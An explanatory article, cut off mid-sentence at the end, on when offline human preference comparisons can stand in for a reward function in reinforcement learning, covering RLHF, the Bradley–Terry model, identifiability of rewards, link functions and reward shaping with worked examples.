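# Learning from human preferences and from explicit rewards: when offline preference data can replace a reward function

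## What is the difference between a reward and a preference?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying things and receiving a score for the results. The score is called the reward, and the system's task is to find the way of acting that maximizes it. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable score, so developers have turned to a weaker signal called a preference, which is a person's choice of the better of two results. Training on such choices shaped much of the manner in which ChatGPT and later language models respond. Often the choices come from a dataset that was collected earlier and that the learner cannot extend. Whether such a dataset can replace a reward depends on what the reward is needed for.

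### A robot in a maze and a prompt with many answers

At each moment, a robot in a maze stands on some square, its state, and takes an action, a move to a neighbouring square. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy may involve chance, so that at a certain junction the robot goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A trajectory is a full run, with every square and every move in order. A reward function gives a number to each state and action, say −1 for every move and +20 for reaching the exit, and the sum of these numbers along a trajectory is its return. A run that reaches the exit in 8 moves has a return of 12, and one that takes 15 has a return of 5. The best policy is the one with the highest average return.

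The same terms apply to a language model, with some simplification, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. In the standard setup, the episode ends after one answer because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The policy is the model's set of probabilities over possible answers, and the reward function assigns a number to each pair of prompt and answer.

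An online learner runs its current policy, observes the results and decides what to try next. An offline learner receives a static dataset and, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it, must learn the best policy it can from that data alone. The usual reasons for accepting this restriction are cost and safety. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists robotics and healthcare among the fields where new data is expensive, and autonomous driving among those where experiments are dangerous. The drawback is that an offline learner cannot fill gaps in its data. If a robot's dataset contains no run that turns left at a junction, the robot has no evidence about what lies that way and, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, cannot test a guess by trying it.

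### Where rewards come from, and why people turned to comparisons

Some rewards come from a program that checks the outcome, such as whether a player won a game of Go or whether code passed a unit test. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) identify coding, formal theorem proving and closed-ended exams as the domains where such automatic checks exist, and they credit these verifiable rewards with the largest recent gains in language models' reasoning.

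Other rewards come from a formula that stands in for progress. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives the example of gold in the video game Dota 2, where players want to win and collecting gold usually helps. Such formulas can be poor substitutes. A common one for text summaries is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that human judges preferred summaries from a model trained on human choices to those produced by optimising ROUGE.

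For some tasks, it is hard even to start writing a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied. The same problem arises in language, as when Lambert asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A program has no correct answer to check the poems against, as it would for a question about who is president of the United States.

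A person could still supply the number, for instance by rating each poem from 1 to 5, but it is hard to rate consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to make fine distinctions reliably on an absolute scale, while comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in tests on synthetic tasks. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for the same reason. Ratings are still used, though, and each one takes less work than a comparison. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which develops a method for learning from ratings, notes that a comparison requires a person to assess two trajectories, while a rating requires only one.

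### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Most later work follows the pattern set by Christiano and colleagues. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers trained a neural network to predict rewards that fitted these choices, and trained the policy on the predicted rewards. As the policy changed, people compared clips of its newer behaviour.

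The researchers knew the true reward for eight simulated robot tasks but hid it from the learner. With 700 comparisons, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong but never matched it on Breakout. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The backflip better illustrates the method's purpose because nobody had a reward formula for it.

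Those results used comparisons collected online, while the policy was training. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the learned reward was poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long rallies. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. The researchers concluded that, in general, people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

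Later experiments with language models made that conclusion look too broad. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For continuing a text in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 judgements of the original model's output worked as well as judgements collected during training. For summarising Reddit posts, collecting judgements during training worked better, and labellers preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data.

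Stiennon and colleagues then collected about 64,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate such references, the figure was 43%. Stiennon and colleagues called their data collection offline, but they alternated between labelling large batches and retraining, so their dataset was not strictly fixed.

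Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to a wide range of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT. Lambert writes that the method is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on verifiable rewards.

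### The three stages of RLHF

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three stages and normally starts from a language model already trained to imitate good answers.

First, people compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. These labels are noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time.

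Second, the developers fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, to the comparisons. Training adjusts the network until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person picks the first.

Third, the policy trains against the reward model. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and high-scoring answers become more probable. No person takes part, so the comparisons can be entirely offline even though the answers are new. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.)

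In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy in this last stage should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The first term is therefore the average score of the policy's answers. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, as the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the new policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy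 puts more probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Moving to 90% and 10% raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and the KL divergence is about 0.37. At $\beta = 0.5$ the KL penalty is 0.18, so the move is better than staying at the reference policy. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so staying is better.

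The main reason to penalise movement is that the reward model is only trustworthy near the answers people judged. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from producing answers too different from those the reward model was trained on. It also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers judged only style, so it was the penalty that kept the text coherent and on topic.

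### What a choice leaves out

Anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preferences. In many of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues saved labour by replacing the human judge with a program that looked up the true rewards of two clips and reported which was higher. But preferences are not enough to work out the rewards. If three answers A, B and C to the same prompt are worth 0, 1 and 3, a person who always picks the better answer will choose C over B, B over A and C over A. That person would make the same choices if the answers were worth 0, 2 and 3. The comparisons show which answer is better (ordinal information) but not how much better it is (cardinal information).

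| | A | B | C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 0 | 1 | 3 | C, B, A |
| Another reward function | 0 | 2 | 3 | C, B, A |

The omission doesn't matter if the policy can give the best answer, because C is best under both reward functions. It does matter if the policy has to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than B is worth under the first reward function and less than B is worth under the second.

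The KL penalty makes the sizes matter too. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. If $\beta = 1$ and the three answers are equally likely under the reference policy, B should appear about 11% of the time under the first reward function and about 26% under the second.

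Real people choose less consistently than the chooser in this example. If they sometimes pick the worse answer, and do so more often when the two answers are close in reward, then how often they pick each one gives some information about the size of the gap. But choices that depend only on differences in reward can't determine the absolute rewards, because adding 5 to the reward of all three answers would leave every difference the same.

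### Three senses of "replace"

The claim that preference data can replace a reward function may mean that the comparisons recover the reward function itself. That requires the reward function to be identifiable, meaning that an unlimited supply of comparisons would determine it. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not affect the choices, so comparisons can recover the reward function at most up to a constant for each prompt.

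It may instead mean that the comparisons recover the best policy, which is a weaker requirement. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same best policy under the RLHF objective. But the gamble between A and C shows that other reward functions that fit the same comparisons can have different best policies. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that if people always pick the better trajectory, the comparisons may not determine the best policy.

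Both of these questions assume unlimited data. A developer with 60,000 comparisons between answers written by an earlier model has a more practical aim, which is to get a near-best policy from the data at hand. "Near-best" means that the policy's average return is within some small amount $\epsilon$ of the highest possible. This is easier than finding the best policy in that nobody needs to know which of two answers is better when they differ by less than $\epsilon$, but it is harder in that an excellent answer may resemble nothing in the dataset. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of compared trajectories. The Pong player that never tried to score fell short of this practical aim because it learned from comparisons made at the start of training, whereas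 comparisons from the whole course of training taught the game well.

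## How can choices reveal the size of a reward?

If people pick the worse of two answers more often when the answers are close in reward, their error rate depends on the gap between the rewards. A developer who knows how the error rate changes with the gap can estimate the gap from the error rate.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption about that dependence is the Bradley–Terry model. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

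$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. It serves as a link function, converting the difference between two rewards into the probability of choosing the first option. It equals one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the first reward grows relative to the second.

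The answers A, B and C are again worth 0, 1 and 3. The table below shows the probabilities the model gives. The last column takes the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which recovers the original differences.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Probability $p$ of choosing the better answer | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| C against B | 2 | 0.881 | 2 |
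| C against A | 3 | 0.953 | 3 |

If the answers were worth 0, 2 and 3 instead, people would choose B over A 88.1% of the time and C over B 73.1% of the time. Someone who always chose the better answer would make the same choices under both reward functions, so it takes noise in the choices to reveal the size of the differences in reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states more generally that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones.

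A developer sees labels and not probabilities, and so looks for the reward function $r$ that makes the observed labels most probable. If $y_i^+$ is the preferred answer in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the rejected one, this means maximising the log-likelihood

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Suppose people compare A and B 100 times and choose B 73 times. If B's reward exceeds A's by $d$, the log-likelihood of these choices is $73\ln\sigma(d)+27\ln(1-\sigma(d))$. It peaks where $\sigma(d)=0.73$, which gives $d\approx 0.99$, close to the true value of 1.

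If B had won all 100 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising with $d$ and the estimate would be infinite. Large gaps are hard to measure even when the weaker answer sometimes wins. Raising B's win rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the estimated difference, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore advise comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

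Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Every answer has a fixed true reward, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the judge picks whichever answer then looks better. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities follow the logistic curve. If the difference between two biases follows a normal distribution, the curve is slightly different, and the model is an older one named after Thurstone.

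There is good evidence that people choose more consistently as the gap between two options grows. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces this finding from experiments on brightness and loudness to a 1951 study of gambles by Mosteller and Nogee. The evidence supports a curve that rises with the gap, but does not single out the logistic curve, which is popular partly because it is mathematically convenient.

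### A constant and a scale

The formula uses only differences between scores, so it does not determine the constant for each prompt. Statisticians often set this constant by convention, for example by making the scores add up to zero.

Choices also can't determine the scale of the reward if nobody knows how noisy the judges are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates judges of varying reliability by dividing the reward difference by a temperature $T$ before applying the logistic curve. Doubling $T$ has the same effect as halving every difference, so judges who label a pair correctly 90% of the time at $T=1$ do so 75% of the time at $T=2$. A developer who observes 75% can't tell whether the judges are reliable and the reward difference is small, or the judges are noisier and the difference is twice as large. The standard model sets $T=1$, which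 in effect chooses the unit of reward.

This ambiguity is fairly harmless for the usual training objective. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$, and developers can adjust $\beta$ by watching how far the policy moves. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that if the developer fixes the permitted divergence from the reference policy, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

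The problem is more serious if the noise differs from answer to answer. A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a small gap in reward, so a pair that sharply divides opinion gets the same small gap as a pair that nobody can tell apart. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each answer has both an average reward and a spread. They prove that comparisons alone can't determine the two, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

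Their remedy is to add two rough labels per answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then under a normal distribution its average reward is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. The labels restore the scale because they are absolute judgements. Comparisons were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary, but a "good, normal or bad" verdict is easier to give than a precise rating.

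### Why the comparisons must link the answers

Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other. The data may show that B is worth 1 more than A and that D is worth 2 more than C. They cannot show whether B is better than C, because adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D would fit the observed choices equally well. Putting all four on one scale requires a chain of comparisons between any two answers. For the estimates to be finite as well, the results must meet Ford's 1957 condition, given in the survey by Fang and colleagues, that however the answers are divided into two groups, each group contains an answer that beat some answer in the other.

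Rankings of whole language models meet these conditions easily. Sun and colleagues cite the Chatbot Arena, where people had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. In reward modelling, by contrast, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. $N$ answers then give $N/2$ comparisons, far fewer than the roughly $N\log N$ needed to estimate $N$ separate scores.

Reward models work because they compute rewards from features of the prompt and answer, rather than estimating a separate score for each answer. What they learn about a feature in one comparison therefore applies to others. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and politeness. If A and B differ only in accuracy and C and D differ only in politeness, the two comparisons determine both weights, so the model can compare B and C even though nobody has. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026)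 confirms that scores built from shared features can be identifiable even when the comparisons fall into disconnected groups.

That link depends on the features having the same value everywhere. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that if the training data contains comparisons within separate domains, such as code, but none across them, there is no basis for comparing scores between domains. Sun and colleagues propose letting judges compare answers to different prompts, and find no theoretical reason against it. Under their assumptions, such pairs differ more in reward on average than answers to the same prompt, so judges label more of them correctly. But they assume that a person can sensibly say whether a poem is better than an answer to a tax question.

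### What if nobody knows the link function?

All of this assumes that the link function is known. Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and also require the curve's slope to stay above some positive minimum over the whole range of possible differences. They prove that dropping either condition can leave even the best policy undetermined.

An example shows why the curve must be known. Suppose the worst, middle and best outcomes of a task have rewards of 0, $x$ and 1. People choose the middle outcome over the worst 70% of the time, the best over the middle 60% of the time, and the best over the worst 80% of the time. The table gives the differences in reward for two values of $x$.

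| Choice | How often people make it | Difference if $x=0.55$ | Difference if $x=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 60% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Middle over worst | 70% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Best over worst | 80% | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, larger differences go with higher percentages, so a rising curve can pass through all three points, and both values of $x$ fit the choices perfectly. Suppose the policy must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 0.6, so it is the better choice if $x=0.55$ and the worse one if $x=0.65$. The percentages show that $x$ is above 0.5, since people prefer middle to worst more reliably than best to middle, but they do not show how far above. More comparisons of these three outcomes would only measure the same three percentages more precisely.

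Wang and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 2 with a similar three-outcome example. One of their two link functions is the logistic curve, and the other is made of straight segments.

Lemma 3 concerns the slope of the link function. If people always choose the better outcome, the function is a step, flat everywhere except at zero, so a difference of 0.1 produces the same choices as a difference of 10. The choices of such a perfect chooser don't determine the value of a gamble. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a related result for noiseless choices between segments of behaviour. Reward functions with different best policies can produce identical choices, so no method can tell them apart from those choices. The lemma doesn't apply to the logistic curve, which is never completely flat, but the curve is nearly flat where differences are large. Wang and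 colleagues note that over long trajectories its minimum slope can shrink exponentially with length.

In practice, a developer with the three percentages above would fit a Bradley–Terry model. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fit puts the middle outcome about two thirds of the way from worst to best and predicts choice rates of 71%, 61% and 79%. These are so close to the observed rates that the developer could not detect the mismatch from a few hundred comparisons. The developer would conclude that the sure outcome is better than the gamble, a conclusion that depends on the logistic curve as much as on the choices.

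Kallus addresses this by using many more outcomes. One could start at the worst outcome, find one that beats it 51% of the time, then another that beats that one 51% of the time, and so on up to the best. Equal win rates mean equal differences whatever the link function, so the steps are all the same size and can be counted. If 55 of 100 steps lie below the middle outcome, then $x=0.55$. Kallus proves that with at least three answers per prompt and sufficiently varied gaps, reward functions that fit the same choices differ only by a scale and a constant for each prompt. No stronger result is possible when the noise distribution is unspecified, since *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows that a shift and a positive scale then always remain undetermined.

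Kallus also measured the harm from assuming the wrong link function. In simulations with ten possible answers and 1,000 comparisons, DPO, which assumes a logistic link, did well when the true link was logistic and got steadily worse as the true link departed from it. A method that estimated the link from the data performed best throughout. An experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed a similar pattern, but it had only four runs, and the judge was a reward model with an artificial link function.

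This solution still requires one link function to hold for every pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that choices alone reveal little without an assumption about the noise. Suppose someone's valuation fluctuates, so that on 60% of occasions the first option is worth 1 more than the second and on 40% it is worth 2 less. That person usually chooses the first option, yet on average the second is worth 0.2 more. They propose recording how long people take to choose, because people tend to decide faster when the difference is large. Quick choices of the second option would then suggest that the option chosen more often may not be worth more on average.

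### What do the fitted scores mean for real data?

Real comparisons may not follow a Bradley–Terry model, but a developer can still fit one to them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what this fitting produces. They start from a dataset of prompts, each with a winning and a losing answer, without assuming that true scores exist.

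A Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly if and only if each answer can be given a positive number so that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. With three answers, the odds of best over worst must therefore equal the odds of best over middle times the odds of middle over worst. In the gamble example, those last two odds are 1.5 and 2.33, with a product of 3.5, while the odds of best over worst are 4, so the fit is close but not exact.

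Drawing the winner and the loser independently for each prompt guarantees that the preference model fits. For instance, developers can take all winners from a strong model and all losers from a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An answer that makes up 20% of the winners and 5% of the losers gets $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. This score measures how typical an answer is of the strong model, which may differ from how good it is. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the preference model may not fit if developers create each winner by editing the loser, since the two answers are then far from independent.

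When no Bradley–Terry model fits, training finds the nearest one. More precisely, it minimises the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the pairs in the dataset according to how often each occurs. The scores therefore depend on which pairs people happened to compare. In the gamble example, leaving out one of the three comparisons changes the fitted value of the middle outcome, again with worst at 0 and best at 1:

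| Comparison left out | Fitted value of the middle outcome |
|---|---|
| Best against middle | 0.61 |
| Best against worst | 0.68 |
| Middle against worst | 0.71 |

The judges are the same in every row, but a gamble with a 65% chance of the best outcome beats the guaranteed middle outcome in the top row and loses to it in the other two.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data. They distorted a set of choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them exactly, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned rewards came close to the same target with and without the distortion. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points without the distortion and 6.6 with it, and more data would not remove the extra error.

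The best-fitting scores can even put the options in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models judges who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others and rely on default habits when they pay less. The fitted scores can then reverse the ranking that the judges would give on reflection. A good fit doesn't rule this out, because choices that follow a consistent habit, such as favouring concise answers, can fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

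#### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model fits, the amount of data it needs varies. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this variation to two quantities. One is the margin, the true difference in reward between two answers. A learned reward model orders a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough when margins are wide.

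Connectivity extends the idea of linked comparisons to reward models with shared features. Two candidate reward functions can be compared by dividing how much they disagree about the training pairs by how much their scores differ on the answers where the developer will use them. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is near zero, two candidates can explain the training comparisons almost equally well and still score new answers very differently.

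Their guarantee combines the two. For any margin $k$,

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{margin}\ge k)\;-\;\frac{D\cdot \text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda},$$

where accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly, $\lambda$ is the connectivity and $D$ is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and typically falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the connectivity takes four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee, and halving the margin takes sixteen times as many.

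To test this in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They took the correct answers from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
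| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but does better than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have much lower connectivity to the test prompts. UltraFeedback, which has a large margin and fairly high connectivity, does best, but it also has the advantage of matching the test set. The evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only four datasets and HH-RLHF is no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having nearly four times the connectivity.

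### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues question whether developers need to know the sizes of rewards. If the purpose of a reward model is to find the best answer, any scores that put the answers in the right order will do. For example, developers often generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Squaring positive scores, or changing them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't affect which answer is kept.

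They therefore suggest a simpler alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single answer won or lost, without considering the answer it was compared with, and use the classifier's output as the score. They also prove that if a model agrees with noisy labels often enough, it will usually agree with the true order, as long as judges are reliable on most pairs. Recovering only the order avoids much of the trouble with the link function, since nobody has to know how a 70% win rate translates into a difference in reward.

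The argument holds for picking one answer from a list, but Sun and colleagues' claim that such a change in the scores "won't affect optimization results" is too broad. The sizes of the rewards matter when a policy faces a gamble or must give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. They also matter in RLHF with a KL penalty, where the best probability for answer B depends on the size of its reward even if the order of the three answers stays the same.

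## Must the reward itself be recovered to find the best behaviour?

Many different reward functions have the same best policy. A developer who only wants that policy can use any of them, so ambiguity in the comparisons matters only if the reward functions that fit the comparisons have different best policies.

### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every trajectory's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. This holds as long as the objective doesn't also include a KL penalty of fixed strength.

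A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. It starts from any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the episode ends. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ then becomes

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The examples below use $\gamma=1$, so rewards count equally whenever they arrive.

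Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it leaves. Let the potential be minus the number of steps to the exit. Adding the change in potential to each reward gives 0 for a step towards the exit, which raises the potential by 1, and −2 for a step away, which lowers it by 1.

| Route | True rewards | True return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | −1, −1 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
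| One step back first | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −2, 0, 0, 0 | −2 |

Shaping adds 2 to both returns. Along any route, the robot gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route. If the robot received a bonus for approaching the exit but no matching penalty for moving away, the bonuses would not cancel, and it could keep collecting them forever by moving back and forth.

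Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the best policy and that, apart from positive scaling, no other change to the reward preserves it in every environment. In any one environment, more changes preserve it, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out the full set in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A changed reward belongs to this set if each state can be given a value such that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals, on average, the current state's value for the best actions and is lower for all others. How much lower doesn't matter. In the shaped maze, the penalty for a step away from the exit could be 0.1 or 100 instead of 2, and walking straight out would still be best.

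### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues also work out what unlimited comparisons would determine if people judged trajectories by their returns. In the table, "logistic noise" means the noise in the Bradley–Terry model, at a known level.

| What people compare | What stays undetermined | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with logistic noise | Rewards of impossible moves | Yes |
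| Full runs from the start, with logistic noise | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable moves | Yes |
| Gambles over full runs, without noise | The same, plus the scale | Yes |
| Segments of any length, without noise | At least the scale; in some environments, everything but the order and sign of single-step rewards | Not always |

Noisy comparisons of segments can determine even the absolute rewards, although choices depend only on differences in return. This is possible because the segments may have any length, including zero. An empty segment has a return of 0, so comparing a single step with an empty segment measures the reward of that step.

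A developer may also want to use the learned reward somewhere else, for instance by learning it in a simulator and then using it to train a robot in a real building. Shaping remains harmless there, but the rewards for moves that were impossible in the simulator may not be. If a door was locked while people made their comparisons, the data contain no information about the reward for walking through it, so the learned reward function could assign any number, which would matter if the door were open in the real building.

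A learned reward can also mislead when the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose an action leads to room X, with a reward of 4, half the time and to room Y, with a reward of 0, the other half. Swapping the two rewards leaves the average at 2, so it doesn't affect the best policy. But in a building where the action leads to room X 90% of the time, the true average is 3.6 and the swapped rewards give 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a source of data would be the same after such swaps, it puts no limit on how wrong the average reward can be for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons based on returns reveal the swaps because people can compare a run that ended in X with one that ended in Y, but expert demonstrations show only which actions the expert takes, and the swaps don't change those.

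### A maze the robot never leaves

In practice, people usually compare segments of equal length and are never asked to compare a segment with an empty one. Skalse and colleagues do not settle how such restrictions affect their results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing only segments of equal length can be disastrous.

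In their example, the robot again gets −1 per step until it reaches the exit. Suppose the learned reward is too high by 2 on every step. The sum over any three-step segment is too high by 6, so the differences between segment sums do not change, and neither do the choice probabilities. No number of these comparisons could reveal the error. But each step now earns +1, so the robot does best by never leaving.

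Whether the error does harm depends on when episodes end. The table compares two cases. In the first, an episode ends when the robot reaches the exit, or after 20 steps if it hasn't. In the second, every episode lasts 20 steps, and a robot that reaches the exit early waits there. The true reward for each waiting step is 0, and the error applies to these steps too.

| Run | True return | With +2 per step, ending at the exit | With +2 per step, always 20 steps |
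|---|---|---|---|
| Exit after 8 steps | −8 | 8 | 32 |
| Exit after 15 steps | −15 | 15 | 25 |
| No exit within 20 steps | −20 | 20 | 20 |

The error reverses the ranking if episodes end at the exit, but if they always last 20 steps, it adds 40 to every run and leaves the ranking unchanged. When a language model gives one answer per prompt, every episode has exactly one step, so the undetermined constant for each prompt doesn't change the ranking of answers to that prompt either.

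One remedy is to set the reward after the exit to 0 and include segments that continue past the exit. Suppose one three-step segment reaches the exit after its first step and another after its third. Their true sums are −1 and −3, so people will tend to prefer the first. With the error, the sums are +1 and +3, so we would expect people to prefer the second. Knox and colleagues warn that this remedy assumes people regard the time after the exit as worth nothing, which would be wrong if leaving the maze freed the robot for other useful work. They also suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often give all episodes the same length.

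### Do people add up rewards?

All of this assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. That is hard to believe in the maze, where every three-step segment that doesn't reach the exit sums to −3. People who judged this way would have no preference between walking towards the exit and walking away from it.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average return that any policy can get from state $s$ onwards. For a segment $h$ that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$, where actions have predictable results,

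$$\text{regret}(h)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{h} r+V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

The two models of choice are then

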